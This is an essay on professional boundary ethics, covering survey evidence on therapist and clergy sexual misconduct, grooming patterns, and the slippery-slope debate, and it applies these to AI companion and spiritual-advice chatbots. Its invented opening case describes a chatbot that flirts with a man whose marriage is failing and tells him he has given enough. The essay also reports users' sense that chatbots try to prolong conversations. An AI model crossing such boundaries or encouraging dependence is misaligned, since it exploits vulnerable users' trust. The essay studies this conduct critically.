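# Professional boundary ethics for AI companions and AI spiritual advisers

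## What are professional boundaries, and which AI systems raise the question?

Professional boundaries are the limits of appropriate conduct for someone whose role gives them power over people who confide in them. Therapists, doctors and clergy work within such limits. The best-known rule forbids sex with clients, but the limits also cover gifts, money, friendship, contact outside working hours and how much helpers talk about themselves. People now bring to chatbots many of the troubles they used to take to a counsellor or a priest, which raises the question of whether the same limits should apply to chatbots.

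In an invented case, a man whose marriage is failing opens a chatbot after his wife has gone to bed and asks how to word an apology. He comes back most nights for the next five months. He describes the separate bedrooms, then the affair he nearly had, which nobody else knows about. He and the chatbot joke with each other, and some of the joking turns into flirting. In the fourth month he asks whether it would be wrong to leave while the children are still at school, and the chatbot replies that he has already given enough. By then he is using one program as a confidant, a flirting partner and a moral adviser.

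Surveys have documented each of these uses. Among Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships, 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, 26% had explored spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with it, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. One respondent writes to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over sex but never vents to friends about them. The survey reports each use separately, so we don't know how many people combine them, as the husband does.

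A marriage counsellor who behaved the same way would be in trouble by the time the flirting began, if not before. The chatbot has no licence, whereas a therapist can lose theirs even over a misperceived boundary transgression, according to Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice*.

### Why professions set boundaries

Clients who confide in a therapist or minister about debts, shame, sex and fear reveal enough for that person to hurt them, and they learn nothing comparable in return. They often come in a bad state, after a death or during a divorce, when it is hard to weigh advice and easy to misread kindness. The professional also has training, a title and, in the case of clergy, some claim to know what God wants, which makes it hard for an uneasy client to object.

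Lampe, Hitching and colleagues (2023), in *Being a ‘good’ doctor*, a review of the literature on doctors' boundaries, describe a psychological and social distance that protects patients from the difference in power between them and their doctors. The distance also has a less obvious benefit, which is that it helps keep the doctor's judgement objective. Similarly, a counsellor who has grown fond of a husband hears his complaints about his wife less objectively and gives worse advice without meaning harm.

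The imbalance also determines who is responsible for a breach. According to Psychiatric Times, patients initiate most boundary transgressions, but the professional is still responsible for preventing them because only the professional is subject to a code of ethics. If a patient impulsively kisses her therapist and the therapist kisses her back, only the therapist has broken a professional rule. In the invented case, a human counsellor could not excuse a breach by saying that the husband started the flirting.

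The professional literature is a sensible place to look for guidance even where nobody has promised therapy, as with the husband, who never asked for a counsellor. Friends discuss each other's marriages with no code of ethics, but friendship offers some protection because it runs both ways. A friend confides in return, gets tired, has troubles of her own and can be hurt, all of which limits how much either person can lean on the other. A chatbot provides none of these limits. One respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey observed that AI does not care about its user, though it is "good at making me feel like it does", and that it gains nothing from what the user gives. Even if a product calls itself a friend, only the user confides, as in counselling.

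### The terms

A *boundary* is the limit of appropriate conduct in a professional role. For example, a therapist sees a client in the office, for an agreed time and fee. A *boundary crossing* is a departure from usual practice, and it may be helpful, neutral or harmful. Psychiatric Times gives the example of a therapist who drives home in a blizzard, sees a patient wading through the snow, and offers him a lift. A *boundary violation* is a crossing that harms or exploits the client, as when a minister borrows money from a parishioner he is counselling through a bereavement. Courts and licensing boards have widely adopted this distinction, which goes back to a 1993 paper by Gutheil and Gabbard, *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice*.

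A list of forbidden acts can't settle which acts are acceptable, because the same act can be acceptable in some circumstances and not in others. A therapist who mentions being unmarried may be building trust with a very ill patient, or may be beginning a seduction. What the therapist does next also matters. If he gives a patient a ride in a blizzard, he can help maintain the boundary by not continuing the session in the car and by asking at the next appointment how the patient felt about the ride.

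Lampe and colleagues add the condition that a violation puts the professional's wants or needs ahead of the patient's. This condition fits software badly, since it is doubtful that a chatbot wants anything. A therapist can do harm by accident, as Psychiatric Times acknowledges, so a definition based on harm or exploitation can cover a system with no intentions, as well as a company that profits from it.

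In a *dual relationship*, also called a multiple relationship, a professional has a second role towards a client. For example, a pastor who counsels a couple might also employ the wife as church secretary. Some dual relationships are hard to avoid. Lampe and colleagues point out that doctors in rural practice commonly know their patients socially as well.

*Transference* means feelings and expectations from earlier relationships that a client directs at the helper. A woman whose father never praised her, for example, finds that she badly needs her therapist's approval. *Countertransference* is the helper's own emotional reaction to the client: a therapist looks forward to one client's hour all week, and keeps putting off mentioning it to a supervisor. (Psychiatric Times treats exactly this reluctance to consult a colleague as a likely sign of countertransference.)

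A *fiduciary duty* is a duty to use entrusted power in the other person's interest and not one's own. If a widow asks a priest about her will, for instance, he must not steer the money towards himself. The medical profession has long held that doctors have this kind of duty, so they are supposed to avoid conflicts of interest as well as resist their influence.

In these terms, the husband's chatbot has crossed several boundaries and holds at least two roles at once. The five months also show *boundary erosion*, because each small crossing made the next seem more normal. Whether any of it was a violation depends on how it affected him, which might not be clear from the transcript alone.

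### Four kinds of system

*Companion products* are apps for friendship, romance or company. They include Replika and Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. *Therapy-style bots* address anxiety, depression or stress, typically through set exercises such as reflective prompts and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Spiritual-advice products* present a chatbot as a religious guide. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) observes that some present it as a deity. *General assistants* such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not marketed for these purposes, but people use them for all three.

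The labels predict rather poorly how people use these systems. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) read Reddit discussions about general-purpose chatbots and sorted the needs people brought to them into companionship and intimacy, coping and psychological guidance, and reflection on moral, existential or spiritual questions. General assistants were therefore doing the work of all three specialised kinds of product. The researchers acknowledge that people who post on Reddit may not resemble other users, so the study shows that these uses exist but not how common they are.

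The terms *companion AI* and *spiritual-advice AI* cover any conversational system that a company builds or a person uses for those purposes, so a general assistant becomes companion AI when someone starts confiding in it.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depend heavily on the question asked. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Young adults are well above the average, as Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional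 support*, reports Pew's figure of 12% for American teenagers who use AI for emotional support or advice.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University classes 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users", compared with Pew's 4%. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Pew's figure is closer to what most people would mean by a companion. The Elon survey is more useful for its findings about the people within its broad group. YouGov questioned 1,000 of them in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points, according to the methodology note by Rainie and Husser (2026). Of this group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, 53% do not, and 15% say that it is more complicated than that.

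In the same survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Companion users were 27% of adult internet users, so that 8% is about 2% of adult internet users. The true share for dedicated companion products could be higher, because the survey recruited people by asking whether they used models "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot", and someone who uses only a companion app might have answered no. Even so, rules that cover only products sold as companions would miss most of the conversations in which American adults confide in an AI system.

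Use of therapy-style bots is harder to measure. Pew's 10% figure covers emotional support from any chatbot, so it is at best a rough upper limit on that use.

Estimates of spiritual use vary with what is counted. Zheng et al. write of millions of people using chatbots framed as spiritual guides or deities, while DeRose's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) describes a small but devoted group. The largest figure comes from OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT, which The Christian Post reports in *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 22 million of those 70 million weekly requests concern the study of religious texts, and 16 million concern practices and holidays. A similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. These figures count requests, not people, and some requests are simple factual questions, such as the date of Easter.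 The requests about belief and guidance are the ones that resemble a visit to a minister. OpenAI's researchers write that AI should not replace spiritual guidance, but users may still treat ChatGPT as a spiritual adviser.

### When a finding about humans applies to a machine

Decades of research describe how therapists and clergy misuse their position, but the resemblance between their conversations and a chatbot's is weak evidence that the findings apply to chatbots. A flirtatious message from a chatbot may read the same as one from a therapist but have quite different causes, so a remedy that works for therapists, such as treating the therapist's depression, may have nothing to act on in a chatbot.

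Under a stricter test, *a finding about human professionals applies to an AI system if the same cause is present there.* Applying the test means identifying what produces the effect in the human case, then checking whether it also exists in the system, its user or the company that runs it.

The reasons for professional boundaries that lie in the client usually apply to AI too, since the client is still a human being. People who are lonely or upset and confide in a listener who doesn't confide in return are vulnerable whether the listener is a person or an AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 38% of companion users agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. AI also has some of a professional's standing. In the same survey, 46% of companion users had complete or a lot of trust in the information and advice that AI gives them, which is substantial, though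 probably less than a devout parishioner's trust in a priest.

It is more doubtful that causes within the helper carry over to AI. Some therapists may exploit clients because their own marriages have collapsed, but nothing comparable can happen to a language model. Self-interest may have an indirect counterpart, since a company can gain from longer conversations or from subscriptions. Of the companion users, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. Their impressions tell us little about how the products were designed, but they are a reason to examine the design.

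The test has two limits. It cannot be applied where researchers do not know why something happens among humans, so those cases need direct evidence on AI systems. And if a cause is missing from an AI system, that rules out only the harm that comes from that cause. The system might still produce the same harm in a way that no therapist has.

Clinicians have long observed that sexual misconduct tends to begin with small departures from practice. We need to know what causes this gradual erosion before we can judge whether it applies to AI. If the therapist's growing desire drives it, it has little relevance to software. If each step instead resets what both people regard as normal, it may be highly relevant, because a language model composes every reply from the conversation so far, which can include last week's flirting.

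## How common is sexual misconduct by therapists, and does it develop by small steps?

In anonymous surveys between the 1970s and the 1990s, about one American therapist in 23 admitted to having had sex with a client. Clinicians who reviewed such cases usually found that smaller departures from ordinary practice had come first. To judge whether a small departure is a useful warning, we also need to know how many therapists make similar departures and never have sex with a client.

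### What therapists admit to

Researchers were slow to ask how often therapists have sex with patients. Pope, Keith-Spiegel and Tabachnick (1986), in *Sexual Attraction to Clients*, describe a 1938 questionnaire to British psychoanalysts that produced no reports of it, and an unpublished 1968 survey of psychologists in Los Angeles County in which 17% of the men in private practice reported it. Courtois writes in *Revisiting the Topic of Sexual Boundary Violations by Psychotherapists* that early researchers who made their findings public faced condemnation and threats to their licences.

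Holroyd and Brodsky published the first national survey in 1977. They wrote to 1,000 psychologists, and 70% replied. Of these, 12.1% of the men and 2.6% of the women reported erotic contact with at least one client of the opposite sex. Pope, Levenson and Schover surveyed psychologists in 1979, Pope, Keith-Spiegel and Tabachnick in 1986 and 1987, and Akamatsu in 1988. Gartrell and colleagues surveyed psychiatrists in 1986. Borys and Pope (1989), in *Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client*, covered psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers together, and Bernsen, Tabachnick and Pope surveyed social workers in 1994. The last two columns of the table show the share of respondents who reported sex with a client.

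| Survey | Profession | Forms sent | Return rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holroyd and Brodsky, 1977 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 70% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Pope, Levenson and Schover, 1979 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 48% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pope, Keith-Spiegel and Tabachnick, 1986 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 58.5% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| Gartrell and colleagues, 1986 | Psychiatrists | 5,574 | 26% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
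| Pope, Tabachnick and Keith-Spiegel, 1987 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 46% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Akamatsu, 1988 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 39.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Borys and Pope, 1989 | All three | 4,800 | 49% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Bernsen, Tabachnick and Pope, 1994 | Social workers | 1,000 | 45.3% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Pope (2001), in *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, combined the eight surveys, which together contain answers from 5,148 therapists. About 4.4% of them reported sex with at least one client. The figure was 7% for men and 1.5% for women. The three professions did not differ significantly once Pope took the year of each survey into account. (For Borys and Pope's survey he gives a return rate of 56.5%, but their own paper puts it at 49%.)

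The reported rate fell by about 10% a year, a pace that halves it in less than seven years. Some of this may be a fall in candour. Borys and Pope, who found by far the lowest rates, offered three explanations, only the first of which would mean that clients had become safer. Therapists may have been behaving better. They may have become less willing to confess, even anonymously, to something that more and more states were making a felony. Or some may have misread a question about sex with a current client as covering only the people they were treating at the time of the survey.

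Their rates also come from very few people. Half of the 4,800 forms asked therapists what they considered ethical, and the other half asked what they had done. Of the 1,021 therapists who answered about their own conduct, four men and one woman reported sex with a client. Two or three more admissions would have changed the rates considerably.

The reported rates also depend on when a client stops being a client. In the 1987 survey, 3.6% of the men reported sex with a client, but 14% reported sex with a former client. A therapist who ends treatment in order to begin an affair can truthfully deny having sex with a client and so not be counted in the 4.4%. Holroyd and Brodsky's 12.1% excludes sex between people of the same sex, which about 4% of the men in their survey reported.

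Between 30% and 74% of the therapists who received a form never returned it, and nobody knows whether offenders were less likely to return it. Many therapists have reasons to hide sex with a client and few would invent it, so 4.4% is probably too low for the period it covers. But that period ended more than thirty years ago, and if the decline was real and continued, the present rate could be well below 4.4%.

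### What patients and later therapists report

Surveys of patients don't depend on offenders' honesty. Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021), in *#patientstoo*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,503 people aged 14 and over in Germany in early 2020. In the sample, 4.5% of the women and 1.4% of the men reported sexual misconduct by a health professional. The 4.5% can't be compared directly with Pope's 4.4%, because the German figure counts patients instead of therapists, covers doctors, nurses and physiotherapists as well, and includes harassment and needless physical examinations.

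Sexual contact alone was less common, at 2.2% of women and 0.8% of men. Of the 36 people who gave the professional's occupation, seven named a psychotherapist. Clemens and colleagues consider this high because only 7–10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy. That share of the sample would be roughly 175 to 250 people, so seven cases would mean that about 3–4% of people who had been in therapy had had sexual contact with a therapist. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be half or double that. Participants were also describing their whole lives, so some of the contact may date from the same decades as the American surveys.

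About half of the participants who were adults at the time of the contact described it as consensual. The researchers reject that description because of the difference in power, as professional codes do. But the participants' answers suggest that many patients would not think to make a complaint, and that a survey asking only about "abuse" would miss them.

For *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, Pope and Vetter (1991) asked 1,320 psychologists how many patients they had seen during their careers who had had sex with an earlier therapist, and how those patients had fared. They did not interview the patients themselves. Of the 647 psychologists who gave usable replies, half had seen at least one such patient, and together they reported 958.

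The psychologists judged that 90% of these patients had suffered harm. They reported that 11% had needed hospital treatment at least partly because of the sexual relationship, 14% had attempted suicide and 1% had killed themselves. Of the 866 patients who had suffered harm, 17% had recovered completely. Among women but not men, harm was more common when the sex began during therapy (95%) than when it began after therapy had ended (80%).

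How the study gathered cases affects nearly every figure. Patients could enter the study only by going back to a therapist, which people in distress presumably do more often than people who feel fine, so the 90% is probably too high for all patients who have had sex with a therapist. The study also left out patients who never trusted another therapist and those who died before they reached one, which pushes the figure down. The psychologists decided for themselves what counted as harm, often from memory, and two who had treated the same patient could each have reported her.

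The causes of the harm are also hard to separate. About a third of the patients had experienced incest or other sexual abuse in childhood, which could account for some of their later suffering. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have attempted suicide anyway.

Pope and Vetter give most of these warnings. Pope's 2001 chapter is less careful, since it presents the 90% figure as a finding about patients in general. But it also mentions other studies that used matched comparison groups and independent assessments, so the evidence of serious harm doesn't depend on this one survey.

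The ban on sex with clients doesn't depend on the 90% figure either. Pope and Vetter compare it to the law against drunk driving, which is justified even though most drunk journeys end without a crash. A profession can forbid conduct that carries a high enough risk of seriously injuring someone else, without showing that it usually does.

Only 12% of the patients had made a formal complaint, although all the patients had a second therapist who might have helped them make one. Patients without that help probably complain less often, so disciplinary records are likely to miss most cases. The psychologists judged that 42 of the 1,000 accounts they had heard were untrue, so false accusations seem to be much rarer than unreported cases.

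### From first names to sex

In their 1993 paper distinguishing boundary crossings from violations, Gutheil and Gabbard sorted boundary problems under nine headings: role, time, place and space, money, gifts and services, clothing, language, self-disclosure, and physical contact. They consider role the essential one. A therapist who is unsure about an act can ask whether it is part of a therapist's role.

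Some of their cases look bad from the beginning. A psychiatrist held sessions with a hospital patient from two to six in the morning, blamed the hours on scheduling problems, and eventually began a sexual relationship with her. In a case they take from the psychiatrist Robert Simon, a patient returned her therapist's library books as a favour, then cleaned his office to pay part of her bill and fetched his lunch before each session.

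Others look like good manners. A patient came in while her therapist was pouring coffee, and he felt it would be rude not to offer her some. She brought doughnuts to the next session. Neither had done anything alarming, but that session was a little more like a visit between friends.

A sudden move from talking to intercourse is quite rare, according to Gutheil and Gabbard. Usually, therapist and patient start to use first names, and personal conversation takes up more of the session. The therapist pats the patient's shoulder, and later they hug. They begin to meet outside the office. Sessions move to lunch, sometimes with alcohol, and then to dinner. They go to films together and finally have sex. Lunch is a particularly common stage. The therapist may claim that therapy is continuing over the meal, but the two are also doing a good deal of ordinary socialising.

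The same paper suggests that a crossing may be less likely to do harm if therapist and patient can discuss it. Gutheil and Gabbard (1998), in *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, give an example. At the end of a frustrating session, a patient asked his therapist where she was going the following week. Without thinking, she told him she was visiting her mother, who was very ill, and he left looking worried. When she came back, she said she probably shouldn't have burdened him with this and suggested they talk about his reaction. He said his own mother had always confided her problems to him and the same thing seemed to be happening again, so the lapse gave them something useful to work on.

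Discussing a lapse with the patient might help because the patient gets a chance to object and the therapist has to describe aloud what she did, which is difficult if she means to do it again in secret. But the evidence consists of clinical cases, which can't separate the effect of the conversation from the therapist's character. Therapists who bring up their own lapses may already be less likely to exploit anyone.

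### Do small crossings predict misconduct?

Gutheil and Gabbard call the usual sequence a slippery slope, though they add that many boundary crossings do not lead to sexual misconduct and are not evidence of it. They write that smoke usually leads to fire but can also appear without it. The first half of that claim goes further than their evidence. Their cases show that sexual misconduct usually follows other boundary crossings, which could be true even if most crossings never lead to it.

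Kroll's *Boundary Violations* (2001) makes this objection most clearly. Kroll accepts Gabbard's observation that boundaries erode gradually before a sexual relationship "in the vast majority of cases", but points out that it comes from looking back at therapists who offended. Anyone who wants to use boundary crossings as a warning sign needs to know how many therapists routinely cross boundaries and never exploit a client.

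Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. The rule combines how common misconduct is with how often offenders and other therapists make a given crossing, and gives the probability that a therapist who makes it is an offender. Suppose that 4.4% of therapists commit sexual misconduct, that 90% of these offenders make a certain crossing, and that 40% of other therapists make it too:

P(misconduct | crossing) = (0.044 × 0.90) ÷ (0.044 × 0.90 + 0.956 × 0.40) ≈ 0.09

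Among 1,000 therapists, 44 would be offenders, and about 40 of those would have made the crossing. About 382 of the other 956 would have made it too. Offenders would therefore make up about 9% of the 422 therapists who had made the crossing. A licensing board that investigated all 422 would look into nearly ten innocent therapists for every guilty one.

The 90% and the 40% are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 90%, which puts a number on Gabbard's "vast majority". The 40% is close to the roughly 39% of therapists in Borys and Pope's survey who had told at least one client details of their own current stresses. The calculation covers therapists over their careers, and even an offender may treat many clients appropriately, so the risk to any one client of a therapist who has made the crossing would usually be lower than 9%.

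The answer depends heavily on the kind of crossing. About 85% of therapists in the same survey had accepted a small gift from a client. If 85% of non-offenders and 90% of offenders have done so, accepting a gift barely raises the probability of misconduct, from 4.4% to 4.6%. About 12% of therapists had gone out to eat with a client after a session. If 12% of non-offenders and 90% of offenders have done this, the probability rises to about 26%. That is a reason to ask questions, although 90% is probably too high for any single kind of crossing.

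A series of boundary crossings with one client is a better warning sign than any single crossing. If offenders were 2.25 times as likely as others to make each of three different crossings, as in the 90% and 40% example, and the three were unrelated, a therapist who had made all three would have about a 34% chance of being an offender. But the crossings are related, since an informal therapist tends to be informal in several ways. The true figure would therefore be lower, though still higher than for one crossing alone.

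### Does one crossing cause the next?

The slippery slope argument claims that small boundary crossings help cause sexual misconduct, which is a stronger claim than that they predict it. Zur (2004), in *Do Boundaries In Therapy Protect Or Harm?*, quotes Pope as writing in 1990 that nonsexual dual relationships are not harmful in themselves but "foster sexual dual relationships".

One explanation is that the therapist already wants sex and takes small steps to disguise this or to see how the patient will respond. The boundary crossings are then symptoms of his intent, and forbidding them would lead him to find other disguises. Kroll leans toward this explanation, and thinks most offenders know what is right, choose what is wrong and work out a justification as they go.

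Sexual attraction cannot fully explain misconduct, however, because most therapists who feel it do not act on it. Pope, Keith-Spiegel and Tabachnick found that 87% of the 575 therapists who answered their survey had felt sexually attracted to a client at least occasionally. Among the men, 95% had felt this attraction, but 9.4% had acted on it.

The other explanation is that each step changes what both people expect. The coffee and doughnuts fit this well because nobody was planning anything. Gutheil and Gabbard write that a patient whose therapist hugs her may similarly come to feel entitled to more signs of affection, and may assume that he will grant her other wishes too. The therapist also changes, and in the cases they have advised on, trouble begins when he stops thinking of therapy as work.

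In *Questioning the "Slippery Slope"*, McRay, McMinn and Meek (1998) compared therapists based in churches with therapists in private offices. The church-based therapists took greater liberties with nonsexual multiple relationships, but the two groups' other ethical beliefs and behaviour were similar. This partial test counts against the idea that loosening one boundary generally loosens the rest.

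This is evidence against a general slippery slope, but it isn't very strong. The therapists were describing their own conduct, and few people describe themselves as unethical. A therapist who works in a church may also acquire a second role towards clients by attending services with them, which may be less dangerous than choosing to single out one client for lunch.

Only the second explanation could readily apply to a chatbot. The studies of therapists do not show how much each explanation contributes, so researchers have to test chatbots directly to learn whether they also move toward misconduct by small steps.

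### What strict rules cost

Some therapists think the fear of a gradual slide from small boundary crossings into sexual misconduct has done more harm than the slide itself. Lazarus, a psychologist at Rutgers University, argued that therapists must not exploit, abuse, harass or disparage a client, and must respect confidentiality and informed consent, but that all other rules are negotiable. He thought that nonsexual dual relationships can often improve therapy, and that therapists who practise defensively help their clients less than they could.

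Zur agrees, and points out that therapists in small towns, on military bases and in religious congregations can hardly avoid meeting their clients outside therapy. Such clients often choose a therapist because they already know and trust him. Zur also argues that strict boundaries can make exploitation easier, because abuse usually happens in isolation and a therapist the client sees only in private has more power over her than one her neighbours know.

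Zur's argument about isolation is plausible, although he offers no figures to support it. It is also relevant to software, since most people are alone when they talk to a chatbot. He is less fair about the slippery slope. He says his opponents, including Gutheil and Gabbard, believe that crossings inevitably lead to violations, but Gutheil and Gabbard expressly denied this in their 1993 paper.

Kroll gives examples of therapists harming patients by being too distant. In one, from the psychoanalyst Ralph Greenson, a trainee stayed so strictly neutral that he showed no concern when a patient told him her baby was seriously ill. At the next session he still did not ask about the baby, and she left treatment, telling him he was sicker than she was. Kroll also cites Dalenberg's study of trauma patients, who were much more upset when therapists refused a personal question or a touch without explanation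 than when therapists disclosed a little about themselves. Kroll acknowledges that these were patients' own accounts, but they show that a refusal can also hurt.

More broadly, Kroll complains that the guidelines turn one school's preferences into rules for everybody. In a survey he cites, almost 70% of psychologists said they talked about themselves as a therapeutic technique at least sometimes. If so many therapists do it deliberately, he suggests, the boundary may be in the wrong place.

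Younggren and Gottlieb (2004), in *Managing Risk When Contemplating Multiple Relationships*, acknowledge that some writers now defend dual relationships as ethical and even therapeutic. They offer guidelines for deciding case by case, which implies that some of these relationships are acceptable. What is acceptable may also vary with the type of treatment, which Gottlieb, Younggren and Murch (2009) examine for cognitive behavioural therapy in *Boundary Management for Cognitive Behavioral Therapies*. A behaviour therapist might drive a patient who fears public places to a shopping mall as part of the treatment, but Gutheil and Gabbard think a psychoanalytic therapist who did the same would seriously need supervision.

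By 1998 Gutheil and Gabbard themselves thought the profession had overreacted. They describe an internist whose patient sobbed during an appointment after several deaths in her family. The doctor telephoned that evening to check on her, and the patient later reported the call to the licensing board as a boundary violation.

In another case, a patient asked a psychiatrist for the names of local churches, and he gave the patient a list that included his own. An expert witness told the licensing board that the patient would probably choose the psychiatrist's church, where the two could end up sitting together and their families might become involved with each other. Gutheil and Gabbard object that this testimony describes only possible events and doesn't show how the psychiatrist exploited anyone. They recommend that boards consider the context of each case instead of working through a list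 of forbidden acts.

Context includes the helper's job. A case manager at a community mental health centre, whose job was to give practical help, took a patient to appointments and brought both their families to the beach. The patient grew strongly attached to her and was furious when the case manager became pregnant and the relationship had to end. The litigation that followed produced no evidence of exploitation or harm, but the licensing board judged the case manager by the standards for a psychoanalyst. A general assistant that helps the same person with a tax return and a family quarrel would also fail those standards, but that failure would be weak evidence of harm.

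## How does misconduct by clergy happen?

When a minister exploits someone who has come to him for help, the early steps resemble those in the therapy cases: longer meetings, confidences, then touch. But a minister can also claim that God approves, and he and the person he counsels usually share a congregation, so she may lose far more than a course of treatment if she resists or reports him. Researchers have studied this much less than misconduct by therapists. *Religious leaders and sexual misconduct* (Mulvihill, Richards and colleagues, 2024), a literature summary from the University of Bristol, found that most academic work concerns Christian clergy who abused children. Very little covers adults, or established faiths other than Christianity.

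### How often clergy make sexual advances

The best American figure comes from *The prevalence of clergy sexual advances toward adults in their congregations* (Chaves and Garland, 2009), which used questions in the 2008 General Social Survey, a national survey of randomly sampled adults. Baylor University, where Garland was dean of social work, puts the sample at 3,559 people. Interviewers normally ask the survey's questions face to face, but respondents answered these privately, so they did not have to describe a painful experience aloud.

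Of the women who attended services at least once a month, 3.1% said that a leader of their own congregation had made a sexual advance to them since they turned 18. For 2.2%, the leader was married and the advance did not lead to an openly acknowledged relationship. The 3.1% figure can therefore include cases many people would judge less harshly, such as an unmarried minister who approached a member of his church and later married her.

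Baylor translates the 3.1% into seven women in an average congregation of 400 adults. Baptist Standard's *Clergy sexual abuse ‘pervasive,’ co-author of study says* points out that this leaves out women who stopped attending after their abuse. If many victims leave, the share among all women who have ever been regular churchgoers could well be higher. But an "advance" may be a single proposition that the woman turned down, so 3.1% is not the share who had sex with a clergyman. There are also too few cases to compare denominations with much confidence. Even if a third of the respondents were women who attended monthly, 3.1% of them would be fewer than 40 people.

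The 3.1% can't be compared directly with the 4.4% of therapists who admitted sex with a client, because it counts the people whom clergy approached, and one minister may approach many. *When Wolves Wear Shepherds' Clothing* (Garland, 2006) describes a closer equivalent, a 1984 survey of 1,100 Protestant clergy in which 12.7% said they had had intercourse with a church member. That is close to the 12.1% of male psychologists who reported erotic contact with clients in 1977, although the church members were not necessarily people the ministers were counselling.

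Complaints against clergy are about as rare as complaints against therapists. A survey in the Dallas and Fort Worth area, also in Garland's review, found that 23% of people who had suffered any kind of abuse by clergy told religious authorities, and 11% told civil authorities.

### Where it happens and what offenders do

Garland's *Clergy Sexual Misconduct with Adults* (2010) analysed telephone interviews with 46 people who had experienced such misconduct as adults, to find out how it happens. The interviewees came from 17 Christian denominations and from branches of Judaism (The Christian Century, *Study finds clergy sexual misconduct widespread*, 2009). Most of the offenders they described were men, but two were women.

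Garland found that the settings shared four features. People failed to act on what they saw, often because they had no name for it. A culture of niceness led members to give a leader the benefit of the doubt and overlook anything embarrassing. Communication was isolated. A family might once have noticed a letter or telephone message from the pastor, but email and mobile phones let him hold intimate conversations that nobody else knows about. Leaders also lacked accountability, since they seldom had to tell anyone how they spent their time and could visit people without arousing suspicion. Each feature makes it less likely that a third person will notice or object.

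Offenders also behaved in five characteristic ways:

- They became a counsellor or a close family friend as well as a religious leader, which gave them a reason for long private meetings.
- They redefined social norms, so that hugs or late visits came to seem ordinary between a pastor and this particular member.
- They claimed the right to put aside their religious role. De Weger (2022), in *Insincerity, Secrecy, Neutralisation, Harm*, quotes a former seminarian who compared a priest's reasoning to taking off vestments: without them, the priest is like anyone else.
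- They used a person's vulnerabilities to limit her ability to act freely. A woman confused by her father's death, for example, may depend too heavily on the priest who is consoling her to risk losing him.
- They gave inappropriate gifts, which can make a person feel both favoured and indebted.

These findings have the same gap that Kroll identified in the research on therapists. Garland did not compare the congregations with others where no misconduct had occurred, and many of those probably also put too much weight on being nice and know little about the pastor's schedule. The Christian Century reports that 92% of the advances in the national survey took place in secret, but so do most advances between adults who are free to make them. The interviews are good evidence of how offenders escape notice, but they don't show how much any one feature of a church raises the risk.

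### How a pastor grooms a congregant

In grooming, an offender gradually wins a person's trust, isolates her from other people and gets her used to conduct she would once have refused. Garland's 2006 review illustrates this process with the case of Susan, a 35-year-old who tells a social worker that she has had an "affair" with her pastor.

The misconduct begins as pastoral care. Susan goes to the pastor because her husband is depressed and hardly speaks. He listens kindly, but he turns the conversation from her husband's illness to her own loneliness, which he blames on her husband's "emotional abandonment". He encourages her to come regularly, and soon she is seeing him several times a week. His diagnosis gives her a reason to keep coming and casts her husband, who might have noticed what was happening, as the cause of her trouble.

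The pastor then gives Susan special attention. They take long walks in a state park, where they talk and pray. Offenders often praise a woman's spiritual gifts and confide in her at this stage. Susan's pastor eventually tells her that his marriage is unsatisfying.

Next he offers her a shared mission. He says she is the answer to his prayers for someone to help him in his ministry. Time with him now counts as service to the church, and if she withdraws, she lets down the church as well as him.

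He also uses religious language as cover for the physical steps. He holds her hand in both of his while they pray, and later he kisses her. When she is upset, he apologises profusely, gives her books on prayer and stops touching her for a while, then starts again. By the time they are having sex in his office, he is telling her he can't imagine God would want to deny them the love they have found.

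The first of these steps are hard to object to. Susan could hardly complain that her pastor had held her hand during a prayer. If a woman does object, the pastor can say he was only comforting her, and she may feel ashamed of having suspected him, which makes it harder to object again. An observer who expected intimacy to rise steadily might also take the weeks without touching as a sign that the danger had passed, when the pastor was actually waiting for Susan to trust him again.

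Secrecy then keeps her in the relationship. He calls her at work or whenever they can talk privately. She can't tell anybody without endangering her marriage, and the longer she says nothing, the more people will ask why she didn't speak sooner.

In the end Susan depends on the pastor to interpret what is happening, because he is the only person she can talk to about the relationship, even though he is causing her confusion. She is freed when she learns something that doesn't come from him. She drives to the church unannounced, sees another woman leaving his office, and knows from the woman's face that she is not the only one.

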